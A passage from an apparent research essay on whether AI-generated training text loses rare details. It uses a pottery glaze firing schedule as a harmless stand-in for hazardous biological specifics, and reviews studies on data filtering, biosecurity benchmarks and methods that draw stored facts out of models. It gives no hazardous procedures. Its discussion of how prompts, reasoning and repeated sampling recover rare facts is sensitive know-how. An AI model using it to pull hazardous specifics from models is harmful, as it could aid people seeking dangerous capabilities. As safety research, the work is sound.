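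where *V₀* is the original variety. For a phrase that occurs 1,000 times, one round removes a tenth of one percent. For a phrase that occurs five times, one round removes 20% and five rounds remove 67%. Rare contexts suffer far more than common ones, as the reassurance requires, but even there most of the variety survives a single copy.

The theory that most strongly supported the reassuring view also predicts a milder effect over one round. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that the harm depends on how much text the writing model learned from, compared with how much generated text the next model learns from. With *β* = 1.5 again, if the writing model learned from a thousand times as much, one round raises the next model's error by about a tenth, and it takes ten rounds to double it. This calculation includes only chance losses, not the further loss from truncated sampling.

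The damage from one round of training on generated data isn't always mild. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When generated data replaced the earlier data at each round, nearly all the damage came in the first round. They don't explain why molecules differed from stories.

The largest experiment on the question covers only one round. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to produce two kinds of text. The first was web pages rewritten as clear prose or as questions and answers, and the second was textbook chapters on topics the researchers had drawn from web pages.

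Models trained only on rewritten web pages did about as well as models trained on the original pages. Training on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages worked better than either alone, and with large amounts of data it reached the same error five to ten times faster. Models trained only on the textbooks had notably higher error on many kinds of text, much as theories of collapse predict.

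The contrast makes sense if most of the loss happens when a model has to recall facts from memory, as when it writes a chapter from an outline. Kang and colleagues didn't test this directly. They measured average error on 15 collections of ordinary text, which would hardly change if every rare firing schedule disappeared, so their study is weak evidence that rare facts survive. Generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, but this apparently did the models little harm, and the study is good evidence that one round of training on generated text needn't harm general ability.

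People who find the reassurance convincing can reply that one round with a chatbot involves much more than one round with OPT-125m. Le sampled without truncation from a small model that had not been trained to please users. A commercial model may be post-trained and sampled with truncation, so the first round already includes the effects of both. Microsoft's experiments during the development of Phi-4 also support this reply, because the model that fell short on general knowledge had learned from the direct output of other models, not from text copied over many rounds.

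I find no good way to turn these results into a single figure for one round, and the researchers don't offer one.

Microsoft's text was mostly meant to teach reasoning, while Le's had no purpose. What people ask a model to write may matter more than how many times models have copied from one another.

### Many models instead of one

Text on the web comes from many models, and a detail that one has lost may survive in another. If ten models each had an independent 50% chance of lacking the glaze schedule, all ten would lack it only about once in a thousand cases.

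Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether variety among models slows the decline. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, then redistributed it for the next round. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. A single model started well but deteriorated quickly. Groups of sixteen started badly because each model had learned from so little text, but they improved. With a larger model, groups of sixteen did best. Adding 10% original text in every round changed this pattern only slightly.

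These benefits took time to appear. The single model still did best on average over the first two or three rounds. A carrier needs only one round, so the slower decline Hodel and West found has little relevance to it.

Commercial models are probably less independent than the models in that experiment, which were trained on separate pieces of text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 everyday categories and, in one further prompt, to pick a word. When the category was trees, 95% of replies were "oak". For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Among the condiment replies other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. People gave more varied answers than the models in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data.

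Unusual answers aren't a sign of rare knowledge, either. Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers, even though it did so poorly on SimpleQA. Parikh's prompts also had hundreds of acceptable answers, so they showed what models say by default, not whether a model could answer a question about one particular glaze.

For carriers, the variety of models matters mainly because the pages from different models add up. If one widely used model can reproduce the schedule and nine others can't, the pages it produces are still on the web. The total depends heavily on the widely used model that retains the most detail, so an average across models would understate it.

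### Average text and text written for a purpose

The same problem arises within a single model's output. The share *q* of pottery texts that give the schedule is an average over all the reasons people have for requesting such texts. If a share *w₁* of texts serves one purpose and includes the schedule with probability *q₁*, and so on, then

*q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …*

If a purpose's own *q* is close to 1, text written for that purpose can contain most of the copies, even if it makes up a tiny share of all the text.

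Suppose the web holds 10 billion model-written pages, and human authors would have mentioned the schedule on one in 10 million of them. Without tail loss, 1,000 pages would contain it, and a tenfold loss would cut that to 100. Now suppose one pottery supplier asks a model for a guide to this glaze for each of 200 towns and posts them all. Those guides make up only one in 50 million pages, but they outnumber all the other pages that give the schedule by two to one.

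| Tail loss | Pages that mention the schedule in passing | Total with the supplier's 200 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 300 |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 210 |
| Thousandfold | 1 | 201 |

A thousandfold tail loss reduces the total only about sixfold. Ordinary measurements would not reveal the supplier's pages either. A researcher who examined a million model-written pages at random would have about a 2% chance of finding one of them.

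The example assumes that the model can give the schedule correctly when asked, which is a separate question. Some evidence suggests that deliberate choices change how varied generated text is. *Gap Detection* (2026) compared undirected text with text directed toward gaps in an existing collection. The directed text was more varied for three of the four models tested and slightly less varied for the fourth, though each comparison was run only once. Le found that selection can also favour rare words. When word-counting models trained on whichever of their outputs were richest in rare words, 56% of the rare words in Darwin's book remained after twelve rounds, compared with 20% under random selection. However, perplexity rose faster, because the selection also kept the errors around those words.

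The best defence of the claim that tail loss protects is that filters can catch the hazardous text that models do write. Two hundred guides to one glaze are much easier to recognise than a passing mention in an article on kiln maintenance. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers had little trouble identifying model-written text that answered a hazard question outright. Developers also commonly remove near-duplicate pages, which may include guides that differ mainly in the name of a town. Selection for quality could remove still more. Qiao and colleagues warn that when developers keep only the generated samples that agree with their real data, they tend to discard valid but uncommon material, especially where real data are scarce. This is a fault in most settings, but here it would help remove rare hazardous details.

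Hazardous subjects also differ from pottery in that many unfiltered models still refuse requests for hazardous specifics, and few people have an honest reason to publish pages of them. Somebody determined to put such details online could also copy them from a human source, so the danger from deliberate posting doesn't depend entirely on what models write.

How much these defences achieve depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the filter lets through 5% of the supplier's guides and half of the passing mentions. Ten guides and 50 mentions would reach the filtered model. The passing mentions would again be the larger group, and tail loss would matter, because without it 500 mentions would reach the model.

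## How rare hazardous knowledge is in training text

Tail loss can keep the glaze schedule out of a filtered model only if few people ever published it. That was an assumption in the pottery examples, and it may not be true of hazardous knowledge. Anything difficult to make requires several kinds of knowledge, and some are far more common in text than others.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Much of what a potter needs is general science, such as how silica melts or why a glaze cracks as it cools, and thousands of pages explain it. Hazardous biology likewise rests on ordinary textbook biology. The firing schedule belongs to a second kind of knowledge, published specifics, which few people have repeated since they first appeared in print. The third kind is practical know-how, which people learn by doing and hardly ever write down. For example, an experienced potter may tell from the colour inside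 the kiln that the thermometer reads low, and never think to mention it.

Tail loss matters mainly for published specifics. Suppose human writers cover a piece of general science in 100,000 documents, a published specific in 20 and a piece of know-how in none. If models mentioned everything one-tenth as often, an equal amount of their text would still cover the general science in 10,000 documents, and a later model would learn it. The know-how would be missing from both the human and the model text. The published specific would drop to two documents, and it is the only one of the three where the loss might affect whether the later model learns it.

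Models have learned the proxy knowledge in WMDP so easily that it is probably common in training text. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored about 87% on that test, compared with 60% for human experts. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models mostly scored below experts on such public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, then quickly approached perfect scores on most of them.

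### What the filters removed

The strict hazard filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase, which used more instructional and specialized text. A weaker version, which let the classifier overrule the word list in the final phase, removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. If these removal rates measured how common hazardous knowledge is, about one document in twelve in the main part of pretraining would be hazardous, and such knowledge would hardly be rare.

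But these figures measure how much text covers a subject area, which is broader than hazardous knowledge. The researchers used a language model to compile the word list from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP, and the list included ordinary words such as "pathogen". The filter could remove a news report on food poisoning if the report contained that word and one other on the list. The researchers deliberately removed more than necessary so that they would miss as little as possible. In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, and those it rejected were only about proxy knowledge.

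In a training set of 100 million documents, the strict filter would remove about 8.4 million whether 1,000 or 100,000 documents contained hazardous specifics. The percentage removed is therefore almost no help in estimating how many documents contain them. It isn't a firm upper limit either, because a document like the kiln article can contain a hazardous specific without using two words from the list.

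This also leaves little direct support for their hypothesis that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. The filtered models, trained without a twelfth of the text, lacked the knowledge, but they would have lacked it whether it had been in a thousand of the removed documents or in several million.

### Document counts and what models learn

A better measure would count the documents that contain a particular fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did roughly this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They searched 2.1 terabytes of text and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born.

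BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents matched the question, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. In a similar set of questions, people who could read the relevant background text did best on the ones with the fewest matching documents, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

To test whether the documents themselves made the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on web text. They then picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every matching document, which removed about 30% of the text, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many matching documents but barely changed on questions that had had few, because the original model had also done badly on those.

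The retraining result supports filtering, since removing documents did remove knowledge. It also suggests that models of that period had never learned many of the rarest facts, or at least couldn't recall them when asked. A model can't pass on what it never learned, so tail loss matters for details common enough for an unfiltered model to learn but rare enough for it to leave out when it writes. As models get better at learning from few examples, more of the published specifics will fall in that range.

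A moderate tail loss also might not lower a later model's accuracy much. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or about ten points for each tenfold increase. If a single subject followed the same trend, a tenfold drop in documents about it would lower a later model's accuracy by only about ten points, unless almost no documents were left. This estimate is rough because the trend is an average over thousands of unrelated questions.

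The counts are also rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten matching documents may therefore include only three or four that give the answer. Most of the trivia questions also had between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, so the facts they ask about are much more common than a schedule found on a handful of potters' pages.

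They extended the trend from smaller to larger models and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks too pessimistic. World-Class Biology, a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 96 open questions that draw on knowledge only a handful of specialists hold. Biologists with PhDs average below 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Beam, a downloadable model from Reflection, scored 37.9%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has about 500 billion parameters, one two-thousandth of a quadrillion.

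The comparison is loose because questions in World-Class Biology require reasoning as well as recall, and the scores don't show how many documents in the training text would have helped with each answer. Recall may still improve with more documents, and newer models may just need fewer of them. But it would be unwise to assume that a detail is safe because models in 2023 would have missed it.

### Tests of practical know-how

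One might expect models to lack know-how that is rarely written down. SecureBio calls its Virology Capabilities Test its flagship test of tacit knowledge. The test asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories and leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone who marked each statement true or false at random would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and about 0.1% of ten-statement questions, so test-taking tricks help much less than they do on WMDP. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%.

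The table shows Reflection's results for 13 open-weight models, including Beam, alongside SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Human experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | 21.1% | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61.0% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 61.6% |

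The columns aren't exactly comparable. Reflection used only the virology questions without images, SecureBio left out questions that the model refused, and the last two expert figures are reference points slightly above the typical expert. Still, the best open-weight models came close to GPT-6 Astra on the two practical tests but scored 14 points lower on rare specialist knowledge. That would make sense if models could learn or infer practical laboratory knowledge from widely available text. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even a model built for programming did about as well as human experts on both practical tests.

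These scores are recent, and they are no longer rising quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

Reflection's comparison also included a filtered model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All 13 models scored at least 48.3% on the human pathogen test, so the filtered model beat the expert reference by more than 17 points on practical questions about pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists no biology filter for Beam, the top scorer at 61%. OpenAI may have aimed its filter at a much narrower range of text than the test covers, in which case the result is not evidence that the filter failed. But it does suggest that a filter can leave a good deal of practical knowledge in a model.

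A model could know such things in a few ways. People may have written them down after all, in scattered theses, manuals and forum threads. The model may work them out from general science. Or its training data may have included the questions or something close to them.

OpenAI tried to rule out that last possibility with a test based on procedures that aren't online. Scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures they had used themselves. For each, they made up three realistic mistakes, described the failed results and asked what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered 48.4% of the questions correctly, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. On 108 questions about errors in commonly published procedures, the model scored 41.4%, while an expert at the same percentile scored 54%.

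If the model had relied mainly on remembered text, it should have done better relative to experts on the published procedures. This suggests that the model works much of this out, but it is only weak evidence because the two tests had different questions and different experts. A third test has 60 multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Its results are harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra refused many questions. The model scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but would have scored 90% if every refusal had been a correct answer.

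If hazardous know-how can be worked out from general science, a filtered model with enough scientific knowledge and reasoning ability could do so whatever other models had posted online, and tail loss would make no difference. How much hazardous know-how can be worked out this way is uncertain, partly because the virology test excludes openly hazardous material. Answering questions about a procedure is also much easier than carrying it out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that scores on such questions don't directly measure laboratory work, and some practical knowledge, like what a potter knows by touch, may never be fully put into words.

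Model-written text could also make know-how more common. When someone asks an unfiltered model why a firing failed, the model may work out an explanation that no potter has published. If the person posts the answer, a later developer can collect it for training. Research on tail loss compares generated text with the human text it came from, so it wouldn't detect such additions. Most troubleshooting advice probably stays in private chats, and some of it is wrong, but the amount of written know-how could grow even while models lose published specifics.

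### The missing count

None of these results shows how often hazardous details occur in real training text. Tail loss could remove nearly all of them from model-written text if most appear in only three documents each, but it would probably leave plenty if most appear in 3,000.

Counting hazardous details in training text would take more than a search for suspicious words. For the rarest trivia facts, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, didn't predict whether a model knew the fact, so they had to count documents that mentioned both. A hazardous detail may involve several quantities and conditions, which writers express in different ways, so experts would have to check many matches by hand.

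Publishing the results would be awkward because the work requires a list of hazardous details, which is roughly what an attacker would want. Counts for each item would also show which details are easiest to find, and if the dataset were public, people would know where to look. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data publicly, but the WMDP documents used to make their word list are available only to people who apply for access.

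A safer version might start from BioTIER, a set of test prompts that SecureBio designed partly to help developers decide what to leave out of training data. It separates information that could contribute to a catastrophe from the great majority of biology and includes 398 requests that a model should refuse. A team with secure access could count the documents that answer each request and publish only the overall distribution, such as how many requests had no matching documents, fewer than ten, or more than a thousand.

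One such count might also indicate how rare the items are in other datasets. For trivia, Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that were rare in one large dataset were nearly always rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. It would make sense to try the method first on something harmless, such as kiln firing schedules, so that researchers could publish every item and others could check the count.

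## Prompts, reasoning and search that bring out rare details

A model that has learned the glaze schedule may almost never include it in an ordinary article but still give it to anyone who asks. Rare details can become more likely to appear when people ask a model direct questions, let it reason before answering or give it web pages to work from.

### Mentioning a detail and answering a question about it

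An article can hardly give the schedule without naming the glaze, so the chance that it gives the schedule is the chance that it names the glaze multiplied by the chance that an article naming the glaze also gives the schedule. Both chances depend on what the person asked for. The invented figures in this table illustrate how large the effect of the request could be.

| Request | Text names the glaze | Schedule follows | Overall |
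|---|---|---|---|
| An article on pottery | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An article on crystalline glazes | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |
| An article on this glaze | Always | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| The firing schedule for this glaze | Always | 3 in 5 | 3 in 5 |

The same model is 600,000 times as likely to give the schedule when asked for it as when asked for an article on pottery. Tail loss could make the schedule a hundred times less likely to appear in the pottery article without changing how likely the model is to give it when asked.

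Some of the sampling methods that keep rare details out of general articles help bring them out in answers to direct questions. Suppose someone asks how long the kiln should stay at 1,080 °C, and the model gives the right time a probability of 60% and a single wrong time 40%. A sampling temperature of 0.7 raises the right answer to about 64%, and always picking the most likely answer raises it to 100%. Both settings favour likely text, and a direct question can make a rare detail the most likely thing to write.

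Asking a model about a subject in general brings out only a minority of the facts about it. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) told 20 models to list every fact they knew about each of 500 subjects from Wikipedia. They compared the lists with about 110 facts per subject from the Wikipedia article and web search results. No model gave more than 35% of those facts, although the reference texts supported 93% of what the most accurate model wrote. The prompt held the totals down by suggesting 50 to 100 facts for a famous subject and 5 to 10 for an obscure one. But when the researchers varied the number they asked for, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still covered only 20.7% to 27.4%. A model's article about the glaze could easily leave out a schedule that the model would have given if asked directly.

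### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact in its parameters (a failure of encoding) or because it stored the fact but couldn't produce it when asked (a failure of recall). Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these failures in tests of 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

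The test for encoding gave the model the beginning of the article, usually about a hundred words, and stopped just before the name or date that completed the fact. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question about what came next. It made eight attempts at each task, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the attempts at either one were correct. The model was not allowed to reason first, because it might have worked out an answer it had never stored.

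The recall test had four questions for each fact, which the model answered without seeing the article. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. Two questions would ask where Oasis first played, and two would ask which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its attempts.

The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall 25–33%. Writing out some reasoning before answering let them recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning recovered only about 5–20% of the facts that models showed no sign of having encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps them find what they have already stored.

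Rare facts were nearly as likely as common ones to be in the model but much harder to get out. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of rarity. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
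| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Older work on rare trivia, including the document counts by Kandpal and colleagues, tended to treat wrong answers as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge. For recent models, that is often mistaken. A detail that seems to be missing from a model's output may still be in its parameters, where a better question or some reasoning can bring it out, so its apparent loss is less reassuring.

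The encoding test overstates what a person asking about the glaze would get, because anyone who can type in the first hundred words of the potters' page already has the page. The recall test understates it, because it requires the model to answer in both directions, and a potter who knows the glaze's name doesn't need the model to identify the glaze from its schedule. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran the other way. In 104 comparisons between questions that followed the article closely and questions in more natural language, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording.

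### How far the Wikipedia result reaches

Facts on even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are probably much less rare than the rarest details, because developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data and many other sites copy it. Calderon and colleagues also dropped any fact for which a model with web search could not settle on a single answer, a check that removed more than half of the 5,000 candidates. A firing schedule that appears on only a handful of potters' pages might have been dropped by this check. The team acknowledges that Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not carry over to other text.

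Smaller models also had gaps. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Those facts came from Wikipedia, so even the 27-billion-parameter model probably misses a larger share of what only a few potters have written down. The 95–98% figure is best read as an upper limit for rare craft knowledge. Running the same test on facts with known document counts would show how quickly encoding declines as facts get rarer.

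A procedure is also harder to recall than a single fact. The glaze needs a heating rate, two temperatures and two holding times. If a model had stored all five and recalled each independently at Gemini 3 Pro's rate for rare facts, it would get the whole schedule right about 10% of the time without reasoning and 40% with it. The five figures appear together on the page, so a model that recalls one is probably more likely to recall the rest, which would make the true chances higher. But reasoning could still matter much more for a full schedule than for a single fact.

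### Why reasoning helps, and how it goes wrong

Surprisingly, reasoning helps models answer questions like where a band first played, which have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, using two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. Each model tried every question up to 100 times. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers that they almost never reached with it off, and in some cases the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled.

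Part of the benefit of reasoning came from computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on the harder question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, which then began to fall.

The rest came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the others to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. A model might similarly reach the glaze's firing schedule by first recalling how related glazes are fired.

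However, the related facts can be invented, and invented facts make a wrong answer more likely. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in the reasoning using web search. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap arises because difficult questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but still there.

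Reasoning is therefore probably least reliable on poorly documented subjects, where a model has few true facts to build on. Choosing only the attempts with no false facts raised accuracy on the harder questions from 27.9% to 31.3%. But that takes a checker with access to reliable sources, and someone who had good sources on the glaze would have little need for the model.

### Training that rewards correct answers

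Post-training for helpfulness tends to favour typical text, which is one reason to expect tail loss, but training models to answer factual questions correctly has the opposite effect. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The models gave short answers without reasoning, and the test questions covered none of the facts in the training questions. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on one set of general questions.

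The training did not teach the models the facts in the test, so it must have made stored facts easier to reach. Before the training, Yang and colleagues had each model try every test question 128 times. Among the questions a model had got wrong, the training fixed about half of those where the right answer had turned up in 9 to 16 tries, and 6–13% of those where it had never turned up. A researcher who asks a model for a rare detail 128 times without success therefore can't conclude that the model lacks it.

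The method barely improved scores on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts on which Phi-4 did so badly. All three models answered between 3% and 6% of its questions correctly both before and after training. Training of this kind can strengthen a correct answer only if the model occasionally produces one, and these models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, hardly ever did. Larger models that have stored more rare facts might gain more, but Yang and colleagues tested their larger models only on the general questions.

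### Questioning a model systematically

Direct questions recover only the details that somebody thinks to ask about. A project called GPTKB avoids this limit by basing each new question on the model's earlier answers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method. The project starts with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for facts as short statements, such as that a person studied at a certain university. It then asks about every person, place or thing named in those statements, and so on. The first run, on the small model GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million statements in 27 hours for $3,500.

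Later runs used stronger models, and their results differ in size and accuracy.

| | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Statements | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Statements judged true | 75% | 94.5% |

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of the GPT-4.1 run, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports its accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same as the questioning moved further from the starting point, even though fewer of the subjects appeared in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements that they could not confirm, and found that 32 were about a real subject but gave the wrong answer, usually one closely related to the right one.

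Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), who carried out the newer run, describe it in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. It yielded about 5,500 statements per dollar. Human checkers judged 2% of a sample of 200 to be false and the rest either true or not fully settled. About 37% of the subjects were missing from Wikidata, and most of these came up only once in the collection, but checkers found evidence on the web that 90.5% of the missing subjects they examined were real. The accuracy figures for the two runs come from different checking methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much the models improved.

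Systematic questioning can bring out a lot of obscure and mostly correct knowledge at little cost. The results may even understate what the models hold, since *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) points out that a better prompt could always draw out more. But GPTKB collects simple statements about named things, such as films, companies and villages. A firing schedule is a set of linked quantities, and the GPTKB results don't show how well models would do on those.

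Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied the same approach to whole articles. Three models wrote roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia entries from memory, a million of them by GPT-5 mini, and the links in each entry became the next subjects. In a random sample of GPT-5 mini's entries on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims agreed with Wikipedia, 1.2% contradicted it and 30.5% could not be checked against it. The share that agreed with Wikipedia fell from 94% for subjects one link from the start to 56% for subjects six links away, while the share that contradicted it never exceeded 2%. They conclude that the model knows things Wikipedia leaves out. That is probably true of many of the claims that could not be checked, but invented details about obscure subjects would usually be impossible to check too.

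One research project has put on the open web a million pages that a model wrote by working outward into less and less familiar subjects. The subjects are harmless, but according to *LLMPEDIA* (2026), each page has a permanent address and a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so a later developer could easily collect them all.

### Prompts that restore variety

Some prompts counter the narrowing of a model's output without asking for any particular fact. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of that narrowing to post-training, where the people who rate answers tend to prefer text that feels familiar. Their remedy, which needs no retraining, is to ask the model for several answers instead of one, each with its estimated probability.

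Verbalized sampling may be no better than simply asking a model for all the answers it can give. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% on a measure of coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 77.6%. Other versions of that prompt came closer or did slightly better than the plain request. Whichever prompt works better, the narrow range of a model's usual output reflects how people ask as well as what the model has lost.

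Asking a model for varied answers can bring out a correct detail without showing which answer is correct. If the model gives the correct firing temperature a probability of only 2%, a prompt for ten possible temperatures might still produce it, but the model would list it with nine others and rate it as unlikely. A potter could test all ten in a kiln, but someone writing a web page would probably publish the temperature the model rated most likely, which would be wrong.

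### Text written from sources

All of this concerns what a model can produce from memory. Many writing tools now search the web or take a document from the user, and put that text in the prompt before the model writes. If the potters' page is in the prompt, the model can copy the three-hour hold from it, even if it never learned the schedule. The arguments about collapse don't apply to details copied this way, because they concern details a model has to reproduce from its parameters.

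The share *q* of pottery texts that give the schedule then has two parts. Suppose a share *g* of the texts draw on sources, a share *a* of those have a page with the schedule among their sources, and a share *c* of those keep it. If *q₀* is the share for texts written from memory, and the texts that draw on sources get the schedule only from there,

*q = (1 − g) × q₀ + g × a × c*

Tail loss lowers only *q₀*. Suppose a tenth of pottery texts draw on sources, one in 10,000 of those uses the potters' page, and half of those keep the schedule. The second part is then five texts per million. If *q₀* is one in ten million, the first part is less than one text per ten million. Nearly all the texts containing the schedule would be written from sources, so lowering *q₀* further would hardly change the total.

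A filtered model could presumably rewrite the potters' page too, since the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use text in the prompt. If the schedule ended up in something like the kiln article, the next developer's filter might remove the original page but miss the rewritten version.

Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, may be a large example of AI text written from retrieved sources, though xAI hasn't explained how it produces the articles. Saeed and Razniewski compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia and with articles on the same subjects that they had a model write from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grokipedia's overlap with Wikipedia in distinctive words was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the articles written from memory. They take this difference as a sign that Grokipedia's model works from retrieved text.

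Yet Grokipedia was slightly less accurate than the articles written from memory. Wikipedia supported 79% of the claims checked in Grokipedia's articles and 86% of those in the articles written from memory. The articles covered Wikipedia's 1,000 most edited subjects, which any large model knows well, so writing from memory was unusually easy. Still, the comparison shows that text written from sources can introduce errors. A search tool may also rank an obscure potter's page too low for the model to see it, which would make *a* very small.

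### Refusals, unusual requests and facts never stored

Many models refuse requests for hazardous specifics, whether the details would come from memory or from a source. Post-training can suppress much of the information a model has learned. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 about 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32 of them, at least twice as many as for any other type of subject. They suspect safety training made it avoid writing about individuals. Refusals should keep most hazardous details out of text that ordinary users request from the large commercial services.

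Direct requests for rare details are also a small share of all requests, and most of the answers stay in private chats, where crawlers can't collect them. The exceptions would be answers that people publish on purpose, like the pottery supplier's.

No prompt can recover a fact that the model never stored, but the model may answer anyway. Giordano and Razniewski also asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden, and told them to return nothing if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An unfiltered model that had never learned the glaze schedule might still write one out, with made-up temperatures and times.

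## Technical passages that models repeat word for word

Even on obscure subjects, models can reproduce some passages exactly as people wrote them, which researchers call verbatim memorization. An unfiltered model that had memorized the potters' page could put the schedule into an article with every temperature and time correct. But models mostly memorize text that appears on a great many pages, and the schedule appears on only a handful.

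### Measuring exact repetition

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a document in the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50, a stretch of roughly 150 to 200 characters. Early versions had the model choose its most likely token at every step and recorded only success or failure. Newer versions calculate the probability of the true continuation. If *p₁* is the probability that the model gives to the first correct token, *p₂* the probability it gives to the second once the first is in place, and so on, the whole continuation has the probability

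*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Researchers can get all fifty probabilities by running the model over the passage once, without generating any text. A model that gave each of the fifty correct tokens a probability of 90% would produce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time, so even a 1% chance means that the model gives nearly every correct token a high probability.

A 1% chance also adds up over repeated attempts. If the passage has probability *p* of appearing in each attempt, it appears at least once in *n* attempts with probability *1 − (1 − p)^n*.

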